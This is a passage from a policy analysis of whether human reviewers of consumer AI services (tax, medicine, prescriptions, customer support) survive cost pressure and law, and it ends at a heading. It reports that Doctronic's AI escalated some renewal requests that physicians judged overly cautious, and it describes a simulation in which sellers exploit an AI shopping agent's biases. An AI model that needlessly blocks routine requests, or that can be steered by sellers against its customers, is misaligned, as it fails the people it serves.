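The reversal appears to have been much smaller. In November 2025, Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the company resumed hiring, and had saved it $60 million. Klarna kept the AI for most conversations and added people so that customers who wanted a human could again escalate to one.

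Klarna's experience is encouraging for escalation to a human, because customers know when a problem hasn't been solved and complain, so the company could see what it had lost. A tax service that cut its reviews too far might get no complaints for years, so Klarna's change of mind is weak evidence that such a company would correct itself.

Facebook closed a service that came much closer to human review. In 2015, it launched M, a free assistant in its Messenger app that could book restaurants or buy gifts. An AI suggested responses, and employees checked them or did the task themselves. Facebook offered M only to a small group of users in California and shut it down in January 2018. It kept a separate feature in which software made suggestions in people's chats without human involvement.

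M was an experiment, and the AI of the time could do much less than today's, so its staff did much of the work. Even so, M shows how hard it is to keep paying reviewers when a service is free and each new user adds to the cost. Lotus Health now faces a similar problem, although a consultation is worth more to sponsors and patients than a restaurant booking.

### How the markets compare

The table compares the five markets. "Legal need" means that the law reserves at least part of the work for a licensed professional.

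| Market | Typical loss from an error | Can customers see errors? | Legal need | Cheapest AI | What happened to the human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparation | Tens to thousands of dollars | Rarely, or years later | No | Free | Growing fast |
| Medicine | From nothing to death | Sometimes | Yes, for prescriptions and some tests | Free | Growing, but few users seem to buy it |
| Investment advice | Can be large | Hard to tell from bad luck | Partly | About $25 a year per $10,000 | Survives at a higher price |
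| Transcription | Usually small | Yes | Rarely | Under $1 an hour | Survives at twice the price |
| Customer support | Usually small | Usually | Rarely | Included in the service | Shrank, then partly recovered |

High stakes seem to help keep humans in these services. People pay for experts on taxes, health and savings, but mostly settle for AI in transcription and support. The surveys found a much weaker link between the stakes and what people would pay. The link may be stronger in these markets because most people already think of tax, medicine and investing as work for professionals.

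Hidden errors may increase demand for a human, as long as customers know to worry about them. The human version has grown fastest in tax, where errors stay hidden longest, even though theory suggested that customers would not buy protection from errors they never see. Taxpayers know that the authorities may question their return, so they can worry about a mistake without ever finding one. Transcription customers, by contrast, can see the errors and fix them for free.

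Medical services keep doctors because the law requires a professional, but TurboTax Live has grown without such a requirement, since Americans may prepare their own returns. Strong price competition alone doesn't explain the differences between markets either. AI is free or nearly free in most of these markets, yet the human version has grown in some and shrunk in others.

How the company earns its money may matter more. Intuit, Doctronic and Counsel charge for their experts, so they earn revenue each time a customer chooses one, and they promote them. Klarna and Facebook didn't charge for human help, so they saved money on every conversation that AI could handle. These cases suggest that charging separately for human help can give a company a reason to keep it, even though separate charging looks like the first step towards removing it. Five markets are too few to prove this, especially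 as they also differ in stakes and in what customers expect.

That reason for selling an expert's time applies whether or not the expert catches mistakes. On its page for health plans, Counsel Health advertises a two-minute response time when a physician is needed, a satisfaction score of 4.9 out of 5 and $381 in annual savings per engaged member. The response time and satisfaction score could stay as good even if the doctors missed most of the AI's errors.

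## What do customers lose if the human reviewer goes?

Customers lose out only if the reviewer's corrections were worth more than the cost of the review. Many reviewers' corrections are not, because people who check an AI's decisions often fail to make them more accurate on average. Reviewers help most when they know something the AI doesn't, or when they notice a fault that would otherwise affect many customers.

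### How a reviewer can make results worse

The earlier break-even formula counted the errors a reviewer catches, but reviewers also overrule answers that were right. Review increases the number of correct results only if

error rate × share of errors caught > share of correct answers × share of those wrongly changed.

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 4% of the tenancy agreements it drafts. Reviewers fix 60% of the errors and spoil 2% of the good drafts. In 1,000 drafts, they fix 24 and spoil about 19. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, the same reviewers fix 6 and spoil about 20, so customers would be better off without them. These reviewers fix more drafts than they spoil only when the error rate is above about 3.2%.

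The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. A doctor who wrongly questions a prescription may delay it by a few days, while a missed drug interaction could kill the patient. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than they fix can still be worth having if the mistakes they fix are much worse.

Reviewers can also defer to the AI too much. Someone who has approved fifty good drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully, especially when tired, and a better AI makes those runs longer. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would help them catch more errors, but they would probably spoil more good drafts too.

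A useful reviewer usually has a source of information the AI lacks. An accountant can phone a client about a strange figure, and a family doctor may remember that a patient stopped taking a drug last year. A reviewer can also take responsibility for the result, or notice that several odd cases have the same cause.

### What happens when people check AI decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and review mostly consists of making decisions.

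The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so adding a human may now reduce accuracy more often. But people working with AI usually did better than people working alone, so a customer who switches from an ordinary professional to a reviewed AI service could get better results, even if the AI would have done better still without the reviewer.

More recent evidence also suggests that reviewers' mistakes can cancel out their corrections, as seems to have happened with the German bankers in Yang and colleagues' study. Doctronic's proposal to Utah describes a study of 500 online urgent-care visits in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Experts who examined the mismatches judged that the AI had performed better in 36% of them. Doctronic's own staff took part in the study, but it is still a reason not to assume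 that the human is right whenever the two disagree.

Human reviewers added information at LendingClub, an American online lender. The company set interest rates with an algorithm and randomly selected some borrowers for a person to verify. *Second Opinions* found that borrowers verified by a person paid significantly higher rates than others with identical visible credit profiles. The reviewers' changes to the rates also helped predict who would later default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. The study attributes this to better judgement of borrowers' risk and rules out higher rates as the cause of the defaults.

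This review mainly served the people whose money was at risk. On a three-year loan of $10,000 at 10% interest, each extra percentage point costs the borrower about $170. Few borrowers would pay $9 for a check that tends to raise their rate, even if it makes the rate more accurate. The study suggests that some of the increase came from caution, as reviewers may have worried about blame or been unsure of the algorithm. Borrowers could still benefit indirectly if fewer defaults let the lender charge everyone less, or if a higher rate kept someone from taking a loan they could not repay.

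A lender has its own reason to keep a reviewer who spots bad loans, whatever borrowers think of the review. A tax or medical service has less reason, because most of the errors its reviewer catches would have lost money for the customer, not the company.

### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has published unusually detailed records of what happened when doctors reviewed Doctronic, a consumer AI service that renews prescriptions. To request a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The AI checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It can renew 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances.

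The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out how physicians' review will shrink:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
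| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician in any phase. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it planned to have a 10% sample reviewed in phase two, which would reduce human review faster than the signed agreement does. The agreement is the better guide, and an April 2026 letter from the state also described clinicians reviewing phase-two renewals soon after the AI issues them.

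Medical Economics reported that the threshold of 250 applied to each class of drug. The agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) gives the same figure. The drug list has nine classes, so a threshold for each would have meant up to 2,250 reviews. If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug, physicians would see an average of 1.3 patients per drug before the AI began issuing renewals by itself, and they could easily see none on some of the less common drugs.

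The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live, and on 20 April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Without that decision, patients could stay on a poor treatment for years. The board also objected that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.

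The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. The reply was a good defence of phase one, but the board's argument applies more strongly to the later phases, in which patients receive their medicine before any doctor reviews the case. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

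Patients may have found it hard to know whether a physician had to approve their renewals. In its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, Doctronic tells them that a physician does not need to approve each one, which is true of the later phases but not of phase one.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

### Why reports give both 91% and 97%

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations, the figure mentioned earlier. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Both figures are correct, because the 91% counts only the first physician's agreement. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests.

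| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought it was right to | 193 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure somewhat overstates the AI's performance, because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had questioned, and they might also have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects pilots to compare disagreement between AI and humans with a measured rate of disagreement among humans. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 9% disagreement is high.

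If the AI had acted alone, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal that neither physician supported based on the information available. Most of those patients would probably have come to no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported by then as no risk, minor or minor-to-moderate risk.

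If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each recommended renewal, each review costs $5. Physicians review about 33 recommended renewals for each one that neither of them supports, so stopping one costs about $165. That is cheap if even a few of the stopped renewals would have put someone in hospital, but expensive if most would have led only to a late blood test. At $5, the review would also cost more than the $4 that the patient pays. That fee looks much more sustainable without the physician, so the company will have a financial reason as well as a medical one to move on from phase one.

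Doctronic's own physicians produced these results, and the state has started an independent review. The figures measure how often physicians agreed with the AI, not how patients fared. A physician who deferred to the AI would agree with it as often as one who had checked carefully and found nothing wrong.

### Reviewers who see only what the AI saw

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which limited what they could add. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a patient's full medical record may contain but a list of dispensed drugs does not, such as recent blood pressure readings, new kidney disease or a pregnancy. A hospital may have stopped a drug while the old prescription still looks active. If the patient doesn't mention the change, it won't be in the AI's file, and a physician who reads only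 that file won't know about it.

Having more physicians read the same file would not solve this problem. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a free appointment with a clinician, but instead recommended that the company encourage patients to accept one of these and record why anyone declined.

Human review of an ordinary refill can be brief too. According to the memorandum, clinics often put requests in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them after a limited look at the patient's recent history. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Patients would therefore lose less without the physician than the board's letter implies, because the board compares the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. However, according to the same memorandum, missing information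 matters most in long-term illness, which most of Doctronic's drugs treat.

The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may also be a chance for a clinician to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. Agreement rates don't measure this benefit, since a renewal can be correct even when the patient has a new problem that nobody asked about.

On the other hand, about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and some of them might run out of medicine without an unreviewed $4 renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. These renewals could make such patients safer even if some go wrong. Whether they do is still unknown, because Utah planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

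Some of the most useful human work in the pilot was on the program's rules rather than on individual patients. Before the launch, outside clinicians recommended removing several riskier drugs from the list. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised further concerns, the office proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and that patients taking them see a physician after about 90 days. Changes like these protect every later patient, so they cost very little per renewal.

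### Why small trials miss rare errors

An AI can agree with doctors almost all the time and still occasionally make a serious error. The table shows the chance that a trial includes at least one such error, assuming errors occur independently. The trial sizes are 250 patients (Doctronic's first phase), 1,250 (its first two phases combined) and 100 (the first stage of a newer Utah pilot).

| True rate of serious errors | Among 100 patients | Among 250 patients | Among 1,250 patients | Errors per million patients |
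|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 71% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 12% | 100 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a reviewer has to recognise the error. If 250 patients pass through without a serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. A clean record in phase one is good evidence that the AI doesn't make serious errors often, but it provides very little evidence about errors that affect one patient in 10,000.

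Even strict pass marks do not separate trivial disagreements from dangerous ones. Legion, another company with a renewal pilot in Utah, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It could meet the second mark with nine disagreements, however dangerous they were. Doctronic's agreement includes the same measure but sets no pass mark for it, and neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's.

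The newer pilot lets an AI write first prescriptions, which is usually harder than renewing old ones. Nolla Health charges from $4.99 a month for the service (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Physicians approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. They review prescriptions for the next 500 patients daily, after the AI issues them, and then check a weekly sample (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). The shorter trial is easier to justify because the AI chooses only from approved creams and other topical treatments for acne that is not severe. A mistake with these is much less likely to be disastrous than one with a blood thinner.

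An AI service can also change after its trial. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the same scrutiny as before, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Nobody can learn from the first 250 patients how the AI will handle a drug it wasn't yet allowed to renew.

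Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that pilots like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The worry is reasonable for individual patients, since 90% to 95% of Doctronic's phase-three renewals would go unchecked. A monthly sample is much better at detecting a new fault that affects many people than at catching isolated errors. If an update caused errors in 1% of renewals, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one faulty renewal, and a sample of 500 would almost certainly include several.

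### When every customer gets the same mistake

An accountant who misunderstands a tax rule harms only their own clients, but an AI with the same misunderstanding could repeat it for millions of people. Shared errors are easier for others to exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes a simulated shopping site where an AI chose among six sellers' products for customers. The AI was biased towards products near the top of the list and those with certain badges and descriptions. The site could rank products by quality or by how much sellers paid, and sellers could adjust their descriptions to appeal to the AI.

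The site and the sellers both learned to take advantage of the AI's biases over 20,000 rounds of trial and error, without ever communicating. Customers' benefit, measured as a product's quality minus its price, was 37.1% lower than in a fair market. Affonso then let customers ignore the AI's choice some of the time and pick the best product themselves.

| Share of choices that customers overrode | Loss compared with a fair market |
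|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 29.7% |
| 30% | 24.5% |
| 40% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 15.1% |

Affonso concludes that human checking is not enough as the main defence. In the simulation, checking one purchase in ten removed only about 9% of the harm, because it did nothing for the other nine. Real customers would do worse, since the simulation assumes that everyone who overrides the AI finds the best product.

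The loss that remains when customers check 50% of their purchases is less alarming than it looks, because it appears to be measured against customers in a fair market who check equally often and so also benefit from checking. At the study's prices and quality scores, a customer who checked half of their purchases would get an average benefit of about 0.30, almost the same as the 0.303 that customers got in a fair market without checking anything.

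The customers here checked the AI themselves, without help from the service's employees. The biases were based on measurements of 2025 models such as GPT-4.1, so newer shopping assistants may be harder to exploit. The comparison between checking and repairing is still useful, because the harm disappeared for everyone when Affonso removed the AI's biases. A reviewer who recognises a pattern of bias and reports it can protect all customers, provided the company acts on the report. Fixing one customer's order leaves the bias in place for the others.

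### Why nobody buys protection for everyone

Individual customers have little reason to pay for a reviewer who finds faults that affect many customers. Suppose an update makes a prescription AI miss a drug interaction in one renewal in 1,000, and each mistake causes $2,000 of harm. The average loss is $2 per renewal. If a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, a $9 review saves the customer only $1 on average, so a well-informed customer would decline it.

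At a company that handles 100,000 renewals a month, the same fault costs 100 customers a total of $200,000 each month. Reviewing a random 5% of renewals would cost $45,000, or 45 cents per renewal when spread across all 100,000, and would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of the mistakes in the first month. If the company then found and fixed the fault, later customers would be safer.

A company can't easily fund sample reviews by selling human review as an add-on, because customers who decline it benefit from the resulting repairs as much as those who buy it. The buyers may also be a poor sample. If they are mostly worried patients with complicated conditions, reviewers might never see a fault that affects routine cases. The company could instead add 45 cents to everyone's price, but a rival that didn't review a sample could undercut it.

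## Can law and liability keep a human where price would remove one?

Law can keep a person in a consumer AI service, but the newest rules mostly guarantee customers someone to talk to without requiring anyone to check the AI's work. Laws that require a check or a licensed professional mainly cover health, credit and insurance. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can also give a company a reason to employ a reviewer if customers can find the error, prove it and collect the money.

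A legal requirement changes price competition because rivals have to meet it too. If every prescription service had to review a sample of its renewals, the 45 cents per renewal in the last section would no longer put a careful company at a disadvantage. How much customers gain depends on what the law requires.

| What the law requires | What a cost-cutting seller will do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
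| Access to a person | Staff a phone or chat line as cheaply as the rule allows | Customers who don't know about an error never call |
| A check of the output | Check as quickly as the rule allows | The check may catch very little |
| A licensed professional | Hire one or leave the market | Some customers can't afford the result |
| Disclosure of the full price | Compete on the total price | Buyers still can't judge the check |
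| Payment for harm | Prevent losses in the cheapest way, human or not | Many customers never claim, and some companies can't pay |

### California's right to reach a person

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026 (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally.

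The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), lets customers ask for a person during business hours with an ordinary phrase or menu choice. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. It may not present a chatbot as a human.

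Legislators softened the bill considerably before passing it.

| | March 2026 | 10 June 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment usually within an hour | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Limit on total hold time | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, for repeated failures | $5,000, then $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |
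| Company must run a complaints process | Yes | No | No |

The enacted law sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives a maximum of $5,000 per violation, while commentary on the March version gives $10,000.

How a court counts violations matters much more than which penalty amount applies. Suppose a company could save $8 million a year by ignoring a million requests for a person. It would owe almost $10 million if prosecutors proved 1,000 separate violations and won the maximum for each, but at most $5,000 if the court treated the whole policy as one violation. The law does not specify how to count violations, although business groups had asked legislators to rule out counting by customer or by call.

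Customers can't sue under AB 1609, because only public prosecutors can enforce it. The National Law Review notes that California's law on companion chatbots does allow private lawsuits. A company also satisfies the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) pointed out that the March version did not make companies record their response times, so the state would have had to prove its case from complaints alone. The enacted version doesn't require records either, and without the complaints process, prosecutors may have even less evidence. They could easily catch a company that offers no way to reach a person, but it would be much harder to pursue one whose waits grow from 15 minutes to 40.

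### May companies charge for the person?

AB 1609 does not forbid companies from charging for a human agent. A prosecutor might argue that a company that demands $25 before connecting a caller is not making a good-faith effort, but no court can rule on that until the law takes effect.

The definition of "services" leaves another gap because it excludes services, or parts of services, that have a free option and invite users to pay for an upgrade. Most free AI chats therefore fall outside the law, and a company might argue that its paid plans do too. Reserving human support for plans starting at $29 a month, as in the case Reuven Gorsht encountered, could well remain legal.

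*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes a PayPal customer who lost $125 to hackers. PayPal's chatbot offered to connect her to a person, but when she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer, four times in all. PayPal is large enough for AB 1609 to apply, but it might not cover a Californian in the same position if a free personal account doesn't count as a service.

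The revenue threshold excludes many of the companies discussed earlier. Intuit, with revenue of about $20 billion, is covered, but Doctronic, which reported annualised revenue in eight figures, is far too small.

Even where the law applies, it guarantees only that customers can reach a person, who doesn't have to review the AI's work. It defines a "customer service agent" as any person who provides service or support for the company. The agent doesn't need the power to change the AI's decision, or even access to that decision. A TurboTax customer could reach an agent within 15 minutes, get help with a password and file a return that nobody had checked.

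### The argument over AB 1609

A branch of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the law. It argued that people get stuck in loops of scripted chatbot replies and that someone who can't get help may suffer harm to their health or job. The union also wanted to keep customer service workers from losing their jobs to AI, but its complaint about loops doesn't depend on that interest.

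The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a survey in which 81% of 594 consumers would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or longer. If those answers are a good guide, many callers would hang up before the law's 15 minutes had passed. The answers come from a 2024 article, though, and support chatbots have improved since.

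A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times and pass the cost on to consumers (CalChamber 2026). Suppose a company usually gets 100 requests an hour for a person, and each takes ten minutes. It needs about 17 agents in a normal hour, but 67 in its busiest hour, when it gets 400 requests. Under the March version, it might have had to keep most of the 67 available. The enacted version lets it call many of the customers back the next day, which answers most of the objection, although the coalition had asked for 48 hours.

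Its warning that time limits push agents to hurry is harder to dismiss, because a company can meet a 15-minute deadline by answering quickly and solving nothing. CalChamber asked whether a company could comply by connecting a customer to "any live representative" or would have to provide someone able to resolve the problem. Legislators granted several of the coalition's other requests, such as an exemption for power shut-offs and telecommunications failures, but the final text leaves this question open.

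The coalition also wanted the duty to begin only once the chatbot had failed to deal with the customer's concern. That would have saved companies a good deal of money, but somebody has to decide when a chatbot has failed. If that is left to the company's own system, a customer who gets a confident but wrong answer will not be transferred to a human.

The Reason Foundation would replace the deadlines with a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or by AI. That standard would probably work better than a deadline for a lost parcel, because the customer knows whether the parcel arrived. It would not catch a hidden error in a tax return, since the customer would report the problem as resolved.

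Internet Works, a trade group, predicted "higher prices or fewer services". Letting customers reach a person probably costs most companies a modest amount. If 5% of customers ask for a person once a year and each conversation costs $8, the average is 40 cents per customer a year. A $9 review of every result costs more than twenty times as much, even for customers who get only one result a year. Handing customers over to a person may also be getting cheaper. According to PYMNTS, Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, so its clients don't pay for both the AI and the agent.

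### Europe's right to a human in online finance

A European Union directive gives people who buy financial services online a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The final text from the Council of the EU (2023) mentions chatbots and automated investment advice as reasons for the rule.

The European right is stronger than California's in two respects. The directive's introduction states that the person must be available free of charge before the contract is concluded. Its binding articles require free explanations of the contract and put the burden of proof on the company, which gives the company a good reason to keep records. The right applies regardless of a company's revenue and has no 15-minute deadline.

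EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). France applied its rules on time, as the government site Service Public reports. Ireland signed its regulations on 3 July, two weeks late, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026). Mondaq reported that Belgium had missed the deadline for national legislation.

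The person's main job is to make sure the customer understands the contract. Someone who explains a loan's repayments may well notice that the customer can't afford them, so the conversation can work as a partial check. But the directive does not require that person to examine how the AI arrived at its recommendation.

### Laws that require someone to check

The EU's data protection law has also given Europeans a right to human intervention in significant automated decisions since 2018. Elliott reports that Colorado will have a similar rule from January 2027. When an algorithm makes a consequential decision against a consumer, the consumer will be able to request a review by a trained person who can overturn it.

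Reviewing only on request is cheap. If one customer in fifty asks for a $9 review, the average cost is 18 cents per customer. This works well for refused loans, because applicants know they were refused and have a reason to object. It does little for someone whose AI adviser has given a pleasant but wrong answer, because they may not realize they should ask for a review.

Some American states require human review before a decision against a patient takes effect. Since 2025, California has barred health plans from denying care on the basis of an algorithm alone. From 2027, Georgia will require a person to review and approve every denial. These rules cover the decisions where an insurer gains most from a mistake. They also make denials more expensive than approvals. For example, if reviewing a denial costs $15, an insurer saves money by paying a $10 claim instead.

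Such a rule can still produce a token check. Cigna's licensed doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Legislators could require insurers to show how many wrongful denials their reviewers reverse, or have an outside auditor plant errors in the files to test whether reviewers catch them.

California's new privacy rules use an incentive instead. From 2027, companies must let consumers opt out of automated systems for significant decisions, unless they offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Elliott objects that this makes human review a loophole for companies rather than a right for customers. The incentive may still produce more reviews than a weakly enforced right would, because offering the appeal spares a company from running a separate process for everyone who opts out.

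The EU's AI Act contains the broadest oversight duties. Companies must design high-risk AI so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such AI must assign competent people to oversee it. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* lists credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for essential public services among the high-risk uses.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies therefore have at least another year to compete without these requirements.

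The Act's high-risk list also leaves out many consumer AI services, such as software that prepares a tax return or drafts a tenancy agreement. For the uses it covers, the Act generally requires that a person be able to oversee the system, not that someone check each result. A bank could probably comply with one well-trained supervisor overseeing thousands of credit decisions.

### When only a professional may do the work

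Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. Therapists there may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

This kind of law takes the unreviewed product off the market, so no therapy company can undercut its rivals by dropping the therapist. It is the most dependable way to keep a human involved, but also the hardest on people who could have afforded only the AI. Utah's waiver for prescription renewals takes the opposite approach, partly because many patients there have no regular doctor.

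People who can't afford a therapist can still use free general chatbots, which probably fall outside the Illinois ban if they don't present themselves as therapy. Someone who might have used a specialised service, with a therapist checking a sample of its conversations, may instead turn to a chatbot that no therapist oversees, in which case the ban would have reduced human oversight for that person. But if the specialised services were careless, some users may be better off without them, particularly if the ban leads them to affordable human care.

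Licensing rules also protect the people who hold the licences. Therapists gain when the law bans a cheap competitor, much as New Jersey's established full-service petrol stations gained from the ban on self-service. Their safety argument may be sound, but legislators should get evidence of harm from someone other than the businesses facing the competition. AB 1609 has less of this problem because it burdens only large companies, but a small rival can still offer no human at all and charge less.

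### Showing the price of the human

Price-disclosure rules address the hidden fees in Gabaix and Laibson's model. The EU directive on financial services, for example, requires companies to show the total price prominently before a customer signs. If every company has to do this, none can win customers with a low base price and make up the difference from those who overlooked the extra fees.

An optional human check usually isn't part of the total price, however. A tax service could truthfully advertise a $1 return and reveal the price of a human review at the end. To prevent that, a rule would have to make companies show the prices with and without a human side by side.

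Such a rule might reduce the number of people who buy a review. StubHub's customers spent about 21% more when they saw the fees late, and people offered a review while they are still comparing prices may be more likely to refuse it. They would at least know the price when they decided. Early disclosure could increase sales to customers who now overlook the review altogether.

Disclosing prices also leaves quality hidden. In Armstrong and Chen's model, inattentive customers assume that every product is good, so a plain statement that no person has checked the answer would address the problem more directly. AB 1609 instead requires a label stating that the customer is talking to a chatbot. A customer who reads it may still assume that somebody checks the chatbot's answers.

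### Making the seller pay for mistakes

When a company is liable for its customers' losses, it will pay for a human reviewer whenever the reviewer saves more than they cost, even if the law doesn't require one. In the student market described earlier, a rule of this kind helped customers far more than proof of what the seller had supplied.

Real companies pay for only some of the losses they cause. A reviewer is worth employing if

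error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error × share of losses the company pays > cost of the review.

The table shows how large the last share must be to justify a $9 review that catches 60% of errors.

| Loss per error | When 4% of results have errors | When 1% have errors |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 75% | No share is enough |
| $5,000 | 7.5% | 30% |
| $50,000 | 0.75% | 3% |

Liability can therefore work well for dangerous prescriptions, even if few injured patients win a case, but it works badly for a $500 mistake in a tax return. A customer won't spend $2,000 on a lawyer to recover $500, and many never learn of the mistake. Class actions can combine small claims, and courts can award extra damages. If one in four injured customers makes a claim, a company that pays four times the loss in each case has the same incentive to prevent mistakes as one that compensates everybody.

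Customers who do sue have to show that the AI's answer was wrong and that it caused the loss. If someone paid too much tax, the AI may have misread a rule, or the customer may have typed the wrong figure. The company holds the records that would show which happened. Its terms of service may also disclaim responsibility, send disputes to private arbitration, or limit damages to what the customer paid. Where courts enforce such a limit, the company would owe users of a free chatbot nothing.

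Small companies may also be unable to pay damages. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets serves 100,000 customers a year, and its errors cost 1% of them $5,000 each, or $5 million in total. Human reviewers would cost $900,000 and cut the loss to $2 million, which is still more than the company has. If every harmed customer claimed, the company would go bankrupt either way, so paying for reviewers gains its owners nothing. This problem is worse for AI than for individual professionals, because one fault can produce thousands of claims at once.

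Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer has enough money to pay claims and can charge more to companies whose checks are poor. The insurer could test a company's reviewers before setting a price, which few customers could do. But insurers may find it hard to price a new service whose faults could affect every customer at once.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses some of these weaknesses. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't use their terms of service to escape these duties.

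The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Under it, an AI's maker could be liable if the AI recommends a dangerous dose, but not if it overlooks a tax deduction or drafts a bad clause in a lease. A separate European proposal would have made it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

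Even where liability works, it may not keep a human reviewer in place. A company facing large claims will compare the reviewer with a second AI model, a better main model, and a policy of refusing risky cases. If the second model catches the same errors for ten cents, the company will drop the reviewer. Customers will be just as safe, but anyone who wants a person involved for other reasons will be disappointed. Liability can also make an AI too cautious, because the company may have to pay for harmful advice but not for an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

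### When is a required check worth its price?

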